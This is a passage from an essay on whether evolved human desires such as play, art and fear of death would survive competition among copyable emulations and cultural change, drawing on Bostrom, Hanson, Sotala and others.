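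Subsistence incomes matter because they leave no spare money for inefficient habits. An emulation that spends a tenth of its working time on music will earn less than an otherwise identical rival that never stops, unless the music raises its earnings in each remaining hour by about 11%.

The outsourcing scenario also requires that human-type minds are not the most efficient kind. The toil scenario requires that whatever love and play contribute to work could be achieved with fewer resources. Both assume that no authority limits copying.

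Without predicting either future, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing good things because it has so far. He considers past success weak evidence because only planets where evolution went well have creatures who can look back on its history. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, thinkers on the others would see a long record of progress.

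### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom calls a conscious agent "eudaemonic" if it spends some of its resources on activities worth doing for their own sake. Rivals that spend everything on competing could drive such agents to extinction, or leave them alive with a shrinking share of the population and its wealth.

Whether eudaemonic agents would die out depends largely on whether they could keep their property. More efficient rivals might seize it in a coup, or influence governments to pass laws that slowly transferred it. In ecology, when two species compete for the same niche, the less efficient one usually dies out. Bostrom is less sure that this would happen with minds, because they can form alliances, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side in return for permanent protection. Even if everyone respected property rights, more efficient rivals would probably reach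 unclaimed parts of space first.

Bostrom fears that a falling share for eudaemonic agents could be a disaster, but he allows that robots without feelings could leave these agents better off, if the robots added more to total wealth than they kept. A smaller share also doesn't mean that their desires would die out. There could be more lovers of music than there are today, even if the universe consisted mostly of something else.

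### Art, humour and play as signals

People joked and danced in the Stone Age, so these habits can't just be luxuries of a rich society. One explanation is costly signalling, in which an extravagant display is convincing because it is hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can sustain a huge tail, so peahens that prefer huge tails get fit mates. A good joke may likewise be evidence of a quick mind. If future minds need to prove their quality to one another, art and humour might survive for that reason alone.

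Bostrom gives three reasons for doubting this. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and emulations wouldn't need mates to reproduce. Second, there may be more efficient ways to prove one's qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on a customer's Rolex, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly wouldn't need to judge it by displays such as humor. Third, some extravagant displays have no value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

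Auditing seems the most damaging possibility, because it would make displays unnecessary even among creatures that still chose mates. It may have limits, since an auditor could probably measure intelligence more easily than whether two colleagues would enjoy each other's company. Hanson (2014), writing about advanced aliens, expects signalling to outlast sexual reproduction. Dramatic demonstrations influence which components designers choose from a library, so components are under pressure to feature in them. But he concedes that the results might not be art.

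Hanson's *Play Will Persist* gives a broader reason for optimism. Many kinds of animals play, including birds, turtles and fish, even though nearly all animals live close to subsistence. Young animals spend an estimated 2% to 15% of their daily calories on play, and it can be dangerous. A biologist who saw sea lions attack 102 seal pups reported that 26 died, 22 of which had been playing just before the attack. Hanson argues that, given the energy and risk involved, play must have large benefits, such as practising skills, discovering new ones and building trust, and that emulations would need these too.

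The seal figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much of their time the pups spend playing, but the calories they spend on play are good evidence that it is useful. However, animals play mostly when they are young, and a million copied workers could share one childhood. Hanson expects emulated children to be rare, because a firm could train one emulation and copy it. Some minds would still have to practise, but they could be a tiny fraction of the total. Adult play is more likely to survive for its social uses.

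### Hanson's emulations

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) accepts most of Bostrom's economic assumptions but reaches a much milder conclusion. He expects emulations, or "ems", to earn little more than their hardware costs and to work perhaps twelve hours per subjective day. Employers would copy the best workers many times, so most ems would be copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people. But they would still have friends and lovers, sing in groups and tease each other at work.

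Hanson expects emulated human brains to keep human motives because nobody would understand the brain well enough to redesign it. Engineers could copy a brain and make a limited set of adjustments, but its complexity would make it hard to remove a major capacity completely. He therefore expects weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting, and thinks the most entrenched features will last longest, including those that support social life and those that humans share with most mammals. This fits Tooby and Cosmides's argument that selection changes the strength of a complex mechanism much more easily than its design.

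Choosing which people to copy would still be a severe form of selection. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson describes emulations as less neurotic, less sexual and less averse to death than people today, though nearly all would be near the range of human variation. He also describes them as workaholics who love their jobs.

Copying could also let an employer satisfy the desire for rest while losing almost no work. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) describes an emulation that is on holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy still desires rest and remembers a life of constant leisure, but 99.9% of the emulations are working at any moment.

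The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that the emulations would be so human. In a post on Econlib (2016), he asks why employers who can copy anyone wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people. In another, he calls talk of the emulations' love lives and religion "silly". Hanson's evidence suggests otherwise, because productive people today are more likely to be married, religious, extraverted and agreeable. But those people have to get through whole lives, with illnesses and family troubles. An employer who needs only one good day from each copy might prefer someone quite different.

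Hanson and Bostrom disagree partly about timing. Hanson's era of emulations might last only a year or two by the calendar, though it would feel like millennia to minds running a thousand times faster than ours. He says something even stranger may follow. Human motives could easily survive that era and still disappear later, once engineers had learned to redesign minds.

Hanson also assumed that emulations would arrive before other kinds of AI could do most jobs. On The Jim Rutt Show podcast, he said he had asked AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10%, which implied that reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. He added that his scenario requires emulations to be the best only at a substantial share of tasks. That is still possible, but it looks much less likely now that AI has advanced far faster than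 those answers implied, while nobody has emulated a human brain. His main reason for expecting human motives to last doesn't apply to minds that aren't copies of human brains.

### Sotala's argument about constraints

Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* extends Bostrom's argument to other technologies. It begins with an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who in 1967 put RNA from a virus in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself. Each time the RNA multiplied, he moved some of it to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to produce a protein coat, and strands that copied faster became more common. Sotala reports that after 74 generations the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

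Sotala thinks that something similar could happen to human nature. At present nobody can copy a mind, merge it with another, rewrite its desires or replace its parts with software. Affection, storytelling and having a separate personality are adaptive under those constraints and may not be without them. As technology removes the constraints, people who modify their minds in these ways will outcompete people who don't. Human beings occupy a small region in the space of possible minds, and Sotala expects selection to move their successors out of it. Sotala doubts that any world authority could prevent this.

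The comparison with the virus makes the danger look greater than it is. Spiegelman supplied what the RNA needed, so it could lose most of its genes and still replicate. Competing minds would have to earn a living at difficult tasks, and would tend to keep whatever helped. Competition would also reduce one of the dangers Sotala lists, that people who could rewrite their desires might make themselves permanently blissful and do almost nothing else. More active people would soon outnumber them. The general point is still sound. Some desires led to reproduction only because people lacked a certain technology, as the desire for sex did before contraception.

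### Whether a species' first environment or its last shapes it

In a 2014 debate about aliens on the website Cato Unbound, Hanson and the anthropologist Jerome Barkow disagreed about how long evolved desires could last. Barkow suggested that we could guess what intelligent aliens are like from how their ancestors chose mates and which predators hunted them. Hanson replied that any aliens we met would probably be millions of years more advanced than us, so their final environment would have shaped them far more than the one they first evolved in. He also doubted that they would still reproduce sexually, since engineers almost never make a new design by mixing random parts of old ones.

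In *Evolution Won't Go Away*, Barkow answered that species change because of selection, not just because time passes. Sharks, for example, have existed for 450 million years. Chimpanzees and humans separated five to seven million years ago and, in his view, still have the same basic emotions. An advanced species can adapt its environment to itself, and he saw no reason for it to want to alter its core psychology. Parents who could edit their children's genes would make them healthier and better-looking, but wouldn't want them to be aliens. He bet that people's lives in a million years would still revolve around sex and status.

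In *The Evolution-Is-Over Fallacy*, Hanson (2014) agrees that time doesn't cause evolution, but says that new technology is itself a changed environment. Even if all creatures controlled their surroundings, he argues, those that used this control to survive and reproduce would become more common, and only very broad and strong coordination could stop that. He calls the assumption that evolution would end the most important fallacy about aliens and our own future.

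Hanson is right that widespread reluctance to change isn't enough to prevent it. Nearly all parents might want children like themselves, but the few who didn't could end up with the most descendants. Still, Barkow's sharks show that a trait can last for a very long time if it remains useful. Barkow wrote that he didn't know whether his view would apply to vastly augmented minds.

An inherited desire should therefore persist if it is still useful, if removing it would damage something else useful, or if coordination prevents rivals from spreading. A species' early history could matter permanently if there are several stable ways to organise a society, because the species' starting point may determine which one it reaches. Hanson allows for this as an exception to his prediction that advanced aliens will be physically similar everywhere.

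Desires might also last longer in software than in bodies, where mutations gradually erode traits that selection no longer maintains. Bostrom notes that error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible. A useless desire in an emulation would then disappear only if someone removed it or if it put its owner at a disadvantage.

In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, Hanson said that poor emulations could live in luxurious virtual surroundings. Another reader replied that if the luxury distracted them even slightly, emulations indifferent to it would take their jobs. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting.

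### Which desires are most exposed

The table assesses nine desires on the assumption that minds can copy themselves and compete for incomes near subsistence. There is good evidence for what most of them did for our ancestors, though the functions of humour, art and boredom are disputed. The last three columns are conjecture. Most of these desires would be much more likely to last in people who still had bodies and gave birth to children.

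| Desire | What it did for ancestors | Would it still do this? | Possible cheaper substitute | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Produced children and helped to keep couples together | Only the second | Copying | High |
| Parental love | Kept helpless children alive | Rarely, because copies start as adults | Training one mind and copying it | High |
| Friendship | Secured help in hard times | Yes, where minds work together | Contracts and records of past behaviour | Fairly low |
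| Status | Brought mates and allies | Yes, if others decide whom to copy or fund | None for the desire itself | Low |
| Pleasure in food | Guided people to nutritious food | No | A power supply | High, but cheap to keep |
| Humour and art | Displayed ability and built trust | Partly | Direct inspection of minds | Medium, and higher for art |
| Curiosity | Led people to learn things before they needed them | Yes, while there is much left to discover | A few researchers who share their findings | Medium, rising later |
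| Boredom | Moved people on from unrewarding activities | Partly | A schedule or a fresh copy | High in routine work |
| Fear of death | Kept people alive to reproduce and raise children | Only weakly, if there are many copies | Backups | Very high |

On these assumptions, Barkow's bet looks much safer for status than for sex. Hanson suggests that emulations might have their sexuality suppressed, as eunuchs did, though he thinks demand for sex and romance will probably persist through the period he describes. He also expects emulations to trust other copies of the same person more than we trust our families. Emulations might therefore direct parental love toward those copies, and devotion to kin could survive in a world with hardly any children.

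If minds could inspect one another, art would be threatened because nobody would need a poem as proof of talent. Friendship could benefit, since sincere affection would become easier to recognise and so more valuable in an ally. Hanson thinks emulations might let teammates read the surface of their minds. He also expects employers to copy whole teams together, which would give members a strong reason to get on.

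Curiosity looks fairly safe as long as discoveries are useful. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson argues that growth can't continue at close to its recent rate for even a million years, and that useful innovation must eventually become almost imperceptible. He thinks humanlike minds might still enjoy hard problems and use them to show off. But by then a mind that wanted to investigate everything might spend a lot of effort for very little return.

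Copying emulated workers could prevent boredom as well as replace rest. According to figures from Hanson's book quoted by Slate Star Codex, mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest, so people need breaks for roughly a tenth of the working day. An employer could avoid these breaks by replacing each tired emulation with a copy saved when it was fresh. If boredom also builds up over a session, the fresh copy would not be bored either.

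Fear of death is the desire most at risk, even in Hanson's relatively gentle future. He expects most work to be done by "spurs", copies of emulations that work on a task for a few hours and then end or retire. He estimates that using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, so with wages near subsistence, an emulation that refused to make them would find hardly any work. By comparison, the typical favoured gene variant in the West Eurasian DNA study had an advantage of just under 1% per generation.

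The emulations that prospered would think of ending a spur as choosing not to remember an afternoon. They would still fear a war that could destroy every copy of them, and thieves who might steal a copy to enslave or torture it.

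## How culture changes what people want

People have always picked up some of their desires from one another. Desires can change this way without any genetic change, and much faster than genetic change would allow.

### How learned values spread

*Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes three ways people pass on attitudes and preferences. Parents influence their children, teachers and leaders influence children who aren't their own, and people of the same age influence one another. Human genes pass only from parents to children. People get their genes once, from two parents, but can pick up habits from hundreds of others over a lifetime. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson compares this to people having many more parents, some of them about their own age.

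If everyone who held a new ambition passed it to one other person each year, it would spread from one person to a million in 20 years. A gene variant with a 1% advantage per generation, roughly typical in the West Eurasian DNA study, needs about 70 generations, or nearly two thousand years, to double its numbers relative to competing variants.

People also choose whom to copy. They may imitate whoever is best at hunting or growing yams, or whoever other people already defer to, which researchers call prestige bias. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, participants in experiments copied prestigious people only when prestige reliably indicated success and they couldn't see success directly. They also preferred to copy people whose prestige came from the same field as the task. So people use prestige fairly sensibly when success at a task can be measured. They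 can't measure whether they have chosen the right ideal of a good life, at least not for decades, so prestige may well influence values more than skills.

Values can also spread because the groups that hold them do well. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* explains this theory, called cultural group selection. Conformity and shared norms make the members of a group more alike in behaviour than in genes. Groups then differ enough for selection between them to matter. For example, a village whose norms lead people to help defend it may outlast or absorb its neighbours.

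Researchers disagree about how much this explains. *Why humans might help strangers* cites some models in which nonconformists do better than conformists, and others in which conformity hinders the spread of helping. The theory also tends to assume that people follow a norm even when they would gain by breaking it. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* reports that, in models, people's biases towards particular beliefs tend to outweigh conformity, and it attributes lasting differences between cultures to norm reinforcement instead.

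### How a habit can spread while harming its carriers

A gene that leads its carriers to have fewer children usually becomes rarer, but a habit with the same effect can become more common because it can spread to other people's children.

Suppose couples with an absorbing habit have one child on average and other couples have two. Children start out like their parents, but 40% of the children in the other families take up the habit as they grow up. If 80 of 100 adults have the habit, they form 40 couples and have 40 children. The remaining 20 adults have 20 children, of whom 8 take up the habit. The next generation has 60 people, and 48 of them, or 80%, have the habit. The population shrinks by 40% each generation, but the habit stays as common as before. A gene with the same effect on family size, passed on only by parents, would fall from 80% of this population to less than 1% in ten generations.

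The example assumes that the habit stays equally attractive however many people have it. If the population shrank enough for people to notice, they might stop copying the habit. Copying from people other than parents can also be useful, because it preserves some traits that are harmful now but may help when conditions change.

Prestige helps both harmless and harmful habits spread, because people who admire someone's success often can't tell what caused it. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by Hanson's interviewer, suggests that by 1870 every nation state had concluded that the British were winning and should be copied. The essay offers this as the reason people all over the world wear suits and play football, though suits presumably did little for British industry.

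### Whether culture changes desires or only their objects

Most people want to be admired, but societies differ in what they admire. A young man who wanted respect might have become a raider in one society, a monk in another and a scholar in a third. Perhaps he would have had the same evolved desire in all three, and culture would only have changed how he tried to satisfy it. Or perhaps growing up among monks would have given him a new desire, for holiness, that no longer had anything to do with admiration.

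We can test these readings by looking at what happens when the admiration stops. If the monk wanted holiness only for the respect it brought, he should lose interest once scholars become more respected than monks, but if he wanted it for its own sake, he should keep praying even where nobody can see him.

Some people do take up what has become prestigious. In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, a post from September 2026, Hanson argues that philosophy, poetry and the arts were once the most admired intellectual fields. When science, technology and business gained prestige by innovating, he says, people in the older fields took up innovation too. On this account, they still wanted status but pursued it in a new way. A reader replying to *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, which Hanson posted a few days later, questions this history, pointing out that Giotto was already transforming painting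 around 1300.

But people also keep values that no longer bring them admiration. *The Big Man Mechanism* models how copying a prestigious leader could spread cooperation. In the model, cooperation spreads under far more conditions when followers keep the leader's habits and later pass them on than when they merely go along out of deference, fear or hope of reward. This suggests why people might have evolved to adopt other people's aims and hold on to them, though the model doesn't measure anyone's desires.

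Culture can probably give people lasting aims that they didn't start with, and it builds those aims out of older motives such as loyalty, guilt and the wish for approval. There is much less reason to think it can remove a basic motive. Monasteries had to enforce celibacy because taking a vow doesn't end a monk's desire for sex.

The object of a desire still affects selection. A man admired as a raider might have had several wives, while one admired as a celibate monk had no children. If the most admired people in a society kept having unusually few children, selection could weaken the desire for admiration. That would take many centuries of steady pressure, and what people admire has usually changed sooner.

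### Foragers, farmers and the return of old inclinations

Since 2010, Hanson has argued that many modern values are a return to those of foragers. *Staying Like Foragers* (2026) gives the current version of his argument. On this account, mobile foraging bands had no ruling class. Members talked through problems until they agreed, and joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate the rest. When they felt safe, they became playful, with more music, teasing and experimentation.

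Hanson thinks farming required people to behave differently from foragers. For some ten thousand years, most people lived in small communities under rulers who owed their position to tradition and force, were not embarrassed by privilege and were not open to argument. In his view, once industry made people rich and safe, they felt able to go back to foragers' ways, which came more naturally. He thinks modern elites, who try to solve the world's problems by discussing them until they agree, are acting like foragers round a campfire and treating the whole world as their band.

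To test the idea, Hanson asked three AI language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify them. Among the changes the models could classify, the share that moved towards forager ways rose from 37% in 1400–1726 to 59% in 1726–1826, 65% in 1826–1926 and 89% in 1926–2026. This rise fits the theory, but the test is weak because the same models chose and scored the changes, and they may have learned the theory from Hanson's own writing. One reader asked how anyone knows that people were egalitarian before twelve thousand years ago, a fair question since nobody from that time left a written record.

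An earlier poll by Hanson fits the theory less well. For *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, he asked people about 16 possible causes of modern changes in values and scaled the answers from 0 to 100. The decline of religious belief scored 100, confidence in rational analysis scored 85, and the idea that traditional norms had come to seem at odds with natural feelings scored 0. The low score gives the theory no support, but it doesn't refute it, because people may not know what motivates them. Hanson also concedes that a poll of historians would have been better.

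If Hanson is right about foragers, his account is evidence that evolved desires are durable. Farming societies taught people to obey for more than three hundred generations, but this only suppressed the older desires, which returned after a few generations of comfort. Selection may have preserved them because farmers could still sometimes act on them, among friends or at festivals. They may also have weakened or strengthened during that time, but nobody has measured this.

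### The dream time

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson places the present between two much longer eras. Our foraging ancestors lived near subsistence in a fragmented world that changed slowly, and he expects our distant descendants to live that way too. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but he estimates that only about 10^70 atoms would be available in our galaxy by then. So growth must almost stop. He argues that population will then catch up with wealth if people remain free to have as many children as they like.

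People near subsistence can't recover from many serious mistakes, so their behaviour has to suit their circumstances fairly well. Rich people can recover from more. Hanson calls our era a "dreamtime", borrowing a term used for Aboriginal Australian beliefs about creation, because people can now act on strange ideas for a whole lifetime without suffering for it.

He also gives reasons why behaviour should stray so far. He thinks people evolved to put more effort into winning allies and a good reputation when times are good, through charity, moral display and patriotism, and by ancestral standards times have been good for the last few centuries. Our ancestors heard stories and music occasionally, in safe company, where getting carried away did little harm, whereas we hear them all day from professionals who are much better at it than anyone in a foraging band.

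Hanson's essay describes both "wildly false beliefs" and "non-adaptive values" as delusions, but only the beliefs are necessarily mistakes. Someone who pays for useless medicine because they think it works is mistaken, while someone who would rather have one child and a piano than four children may not be wrong about anything. The distant descendants Hanson imagines might disapprove of both people, but they would have grounds to correct only the first.

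The forecast of a return to subsistence depends on people being free to reproduce, and one reader replied that whoever is in charge would probably restrict births wherever they caused trouble. In *dreamtime drift*, written shortly before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, Hanson says he had noticed the fall in cultural variety and selection but had missed that cultures were also changing faster from within. He adds that he had not thought much about how the effects would change during the dream time, or how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

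### Cultural drift

Hanson's recent work on "cultural drift" tries to fill that gap. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outside summary of a 2024 talk, begins with his claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. In the interview, Hanson supports this by saying that more of today's life descends from species in habitats broken into small areas with many species, such as coral reefs and rainforests, than from species in large, unbroken habitats. He thinks the same is true of whole cultures, because everyone in a society has to share some norms, and those norms can improve only if societies with better ones replace or influence the others.

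In 1700, by his estimate, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. War, famine and disease were common, so a village with a harmful marriage custom might shrink until its neighbours absorbed it. Governments then merged these villages into one or two hundred nations, whose elites have since formed something close to a single world culture. The remaining cultures are rich and peaceful, and hardly ever die. The world economy now doubles in under 20 years instead of about a thousand, so norms have to keep up with conditions that change about fifty times as fast.

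A made-up example shows why variety matters. Suppose conditions change, and each culture independently has a 10% chance of having a norm that suits the new conditions. Among 100 cultures, at least one will almost certainly have it (the chance that none does is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000), and the rest can copy that culture or lose ground to it. A single world culture would have a 90% chance of lacking such a norm, and it would have no other culture to copy.

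Hanson doesn't think this applies to everything people learn. Firms can try out new products and working practices on a small scale, and they are improving these faster than ever. He sees the problem in basic goals and morals, because communities punish people who depart from them on their own.

In September 2026 he decided that lower variety, weaker selection and faster-changing conditions were not enough to explain how quickly norms had changed. He now mainly blames people's enthusiasm for changing norms. A firm soon learns that a product has failed, but a new norm about marriage may take a century to show its effect on a society. He thinks people should innovate only as fast as they get feedback. Instead, he says, modern societies gave their highest honours to cultural activists and put teenagers together in schools, where they formed their own youth movements.

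"Drift" is a slightly misleading word here, because value drift normally means change that nobody chose and that happened for no good reason. Many of the changes on Hanson's list were chosen by people who argued for them at length. He calls them drift because the arguments weren't based on evidence about whether a society with the new norm would last. A change can therefore be drift in his sense and still be a great moral improvement, as the rejection of slavery was.

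There is also some tension between drift, which would change norms in no particular direction, and a return to forager values, which would move them back towards old ones. Hanson combines the two by saying that weak selection has let culture slide towards what people find natural. If so, evolved desires are shaping culture more than they did in 1700, even as modern culture becomes worse at reproducing itself.

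### Survey evidence on wealth and values

If wealth releases inclinations that all humans share, then people everywhere should change in similar ways as they get richer. Some evidence supports this. *Cultures and Persons* reviews work by the political scientist Christian Welzel on "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. These values rose in almost all the nations he sampled. Across 49 nations, greater wealth predicted a later rise in emancipative values, which also predicted later growth in wealth. Welzel had to extrapolate some of the earlier data because many countries joined the surveys late.

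The largest test, *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024), had more mixed results. It used 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the period. But national averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, especially those on matters such as homosexuality, divorce and children's obedience. Wealth was correlated with distinctive values in Europe, but the study detected no such correlation in Asia or Africa.

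Income per head in both Hong Kong and Canada rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020, but their values moved further apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average view of whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the direction the forager theory predicts, but the gap between them grew by half. Over roughly the same period, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell slightly in Canada. Hong Kong's transfer to Chinese rule in 1997 may have played a part. Even so, local traditions seem to have a large influence on how wealth changes people's values, which counts against the idea that wealth simply releases universal inclinations.

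The same results count against the claim that there is a single world culture. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson called them "mildly good news", but argued that elites around the world are probably much closer to the rich Western pattern and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. He also thought the variety was still much too low. The survey sampled whole populations, so it can't show whether he is right about elites. Jackson and Medvedev also found that the divergence slowed over time, with no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s in the countries they could follow throughout.

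The questions are mostly about what people approve of, so none of this measures desires directly. Someone can come to accept divorce in general and still want a lifelong marriage as much as before.

### Objections to calling modern culture maladaptive

Hanson doesn't always make clear what a norm is failing to do when he calls it maladaptive. A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* objects that he conflates a culture's ability to spread with its effect on how many children its members have. The two can differ, as with the habit that shrinks a population while 80% of its members continue to have it. Judged by its ability to spread, modern culture has been extremely successful, and most of the peasant cultures of 1700 failed, since they no longer exist.

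In the interview, Hanson defines a culture's fitness as its ability to produce copies, whether through births or by recruiting outsiders. That definition is reasonable, but it means his claim that low birth rates are a sign of maladaptation depends on a forecast that modern culture will eventually run out of other people's children to recruit. The best reason to think it might is that insular religious groups keep most of their children in the group.

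Others think modern culture spread because it is better. A reader of Caplan's *Hanson-Caplan* (2026), a conversation between the two economists, says Caplan took this for granted and that it is incompatible with Hanson's forecast, but the two can be compatible. Hanson agrees that other countries copied the West because it was visibly winning, but the West they copied had large families and, by present standards, strict morals. Western societies have since changed many of their norms, so their earlier success is poor evidence of how the newer norms will do.

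In a reply to Hanson's September post, a reader challenges the idea that societies get no useful feedback on norms, listing practices that people took up and later dropped or restricted after seeing the results. Wet nursing spread from European nobles to much of the population and then died out. Factory work for children became normal in industrial cities and then illegal. Courts routinely gave mothers custody after a divorce, then moved towards sharing it. The reader's explanations are debatable, and the reader accepts that families had to become rich enough to manage without children's wages before child labour could end. But the list shows that societies can correct norms within a few generations without collapsing.

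Most of these practices visibly harmed particular children. Hanson is more worried about harm spread across a whole society that takes a century to appear, and the examples provide little evidence about that kind of harm. Falling birth rates, though, are already visible, so they will test whether people can correct a norm that does most of its harm in the future.

Hanson also expects a shrinking population to nearly stop innovation, which would make decline harder to reverse. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, doubt this because scientific institutions and formal education have made innovation depend less on the number of people. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics, though he accepts that human-level AI could replace the missing innovators if it were cheap enough. The interviewer agrees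 with Hanson that modern culture is badly adapted, but doubts that anyone can forecast a collapse in the twenty-second century from models of population and innovation.

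## Whether selection on desires could be stopped or steered

Genes, markets and culture can all change what people want without anybody intending it, so people who want their descendants to keep some present desires might try to intervene. Bostrom considers how they could do this in the futures he fears most, where eudaemonic agents (conscious beings that still do some things for their own sake) are displaced by rivals that devote all their resources to competing.

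Bostrom sees only two solutions. People could prevent such rivals from arising, or they could change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents do best. He doesn't think it would be enough for some people to choose to live well, because those who did whatever increased their numbers would eventually take over.

### Preventing rivals from arising

Random copying errors look fairly easy to prevent. The makers of emulations could check each copy against the original before running it. Engineers could encrypt the control systems of self-copying machines, so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. Even biological parents could scan embryos for unwanted mutations, or clone themselves to avoid reshuffling their genes.

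New kinds of mind could arise even if every mind were copied without error. An emulation might rent a new mental module, enhance its memory or adopt a new idea, and nobody could predict the effects of every combination. A child with ordinary genes might also grow up to be ruthlessly competitive. To rule all this out, a society might have to ban enhancement, personal experimentation and social change. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

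Another problem is that some people already have these inclinations. Bostrom assumes that at least a few of them would upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure if that increased their fitness. If they were one in a million of the first emulations and doubled in number relative to the rest every month, they would be a majority within 20 months. Bostrom sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

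Partial control would not achieve much, because selection would continue among whatever escaped it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes this point about pests and germs in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Those best at evading control reproduce, and after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. Bostrom therefore treats prevention as a supplement to other measures. Governments might, for instance, ban powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

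### Taxing competition and subsidising play

Laws and customs already affect which ways of life spread, and Bostrom suggests using them deliberately. He is concerned only with rivals that would shrink the total space in which eudaemonic agents can live. He doesn't want to favour these agents everywhere, because unfeeling machines could do a lot of useful work for them. A ban on outsourcing one's thinking would often rule out the most efficient way to do a job, so he prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents.

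A made-up example shows how a subsidy could stop selection against a desire for music. Minds that never stop working earn 100 units each, while minds that spend a tenth of their time on music earn 90. If minds copy themselves whenever they can afford to, the musicians will become a smaller share of the population. If one mind in ten is a musician, a tax of 1 unit on each worker pays for a subsidy of 9 units to each musician, and everybody ends up with 99. If nine minds in ten are musicians, each worker has to pay 9 units to give each musician 1, and everybody ends up with 91. The subsidy removes the workers' advantage in both cases, but each worker pays far more when musicians are common.

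Bostrom gives three reasons for doubting that a free market would be enough to support musicians without a subsidy, even though people who love music could pay for it themselves, as people now pay for holidays.

One reason is that property rights may fail, which would let rivals take what eudaemonic agents own.

Another problem is that the eudaemonic population may shrink over time. Some agents will change their minds or have children who don't share their tastes, and these losses will add up unless as many people convert in the other direction. If 2% left in each generation and nobody joined, 13% would remain after 100 generations. Bostrom suggests that "safety pacts" might help. Before altering their own mind, a person would give a trusted agent, perhaps a copy of themselves, the power to undo the change if the earlier self would have disapproved. This could protect people who experiment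 on their own minds, but it wouldn't do much about children who disagree with their parents.

The third reason is the free-rider problem. A million people might all want there to be music lovers in the distant future. None of them can make a noticeable difference alone, so each spends their money on something else, and the music lovers die out. All of them might have preferred that everyone paid into a common fund.

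The free-rider problem applies much more to what people want for others in the far future than to what they want for themselves. Someone who enjoys music has good reason to buy a concert ticket. So a market could serve people's present desires very well and still do little to ensure that anyone has them later.

### Why Bostrom thinks it would take a singleton

A government can tax only the minds it controls. In the example, a country where one mind in ten is a musician earns 99 units per head, while a neighbour that has only workers earns 100. If both countries invest in growth, the neighbour will gradually outgrow the country with the musicians. Bostrom concludes that controlling evolution locally only moves selection up to the level of countries. Leaders who foresaw this might even abandon the musicians before the neighbour overtook their country.

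He therefore thinks only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It would have no outside competitors to punish it for being less productive than it could be.

A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. Bostrom also counts a moral code, if people shared it widely enough to keep enforcing it. A singleton could interfere little with daily life and allow experiments, because it could step in if one turned out badly. To keep control across space, it could give all its colonists a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws and to pass that desire on. It could also put off settling distant stars until it knew how to do this reliably.

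Removing outside competitors would still leave competition inside the singleton. As Hanson argues about governments that control reproduction, selection would favour minds that were good at winning officials' approval. Officials would have to decide which minds count as eudaemonic, and minds that convincingly pretended to love music would collect the subsidy. A singleton that could inspect minds directly might avoid this, but many people would find that much access to their thoughts frightening.

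Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He treats which policies to promote now as a separate question, and says we don't know whether the bad futures would happen by default.

### Assadi's three conditions

Bostrom's argument offers one way out, and Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers two more. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad. There can also be plenty of competition without the future being evolutionary, for example if people deliberately set up markets and elections because they like the results.

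Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, farmers tended to win. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

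The example shows that competition can transform human life against most people's interests without any villain or any single bad decision. Assadi presents it only as a plausible reading of the evidence. People's way of life also changed much more than their desires did. If Hanson is right, forager inclinations survived under farming and came back when people grew rich.

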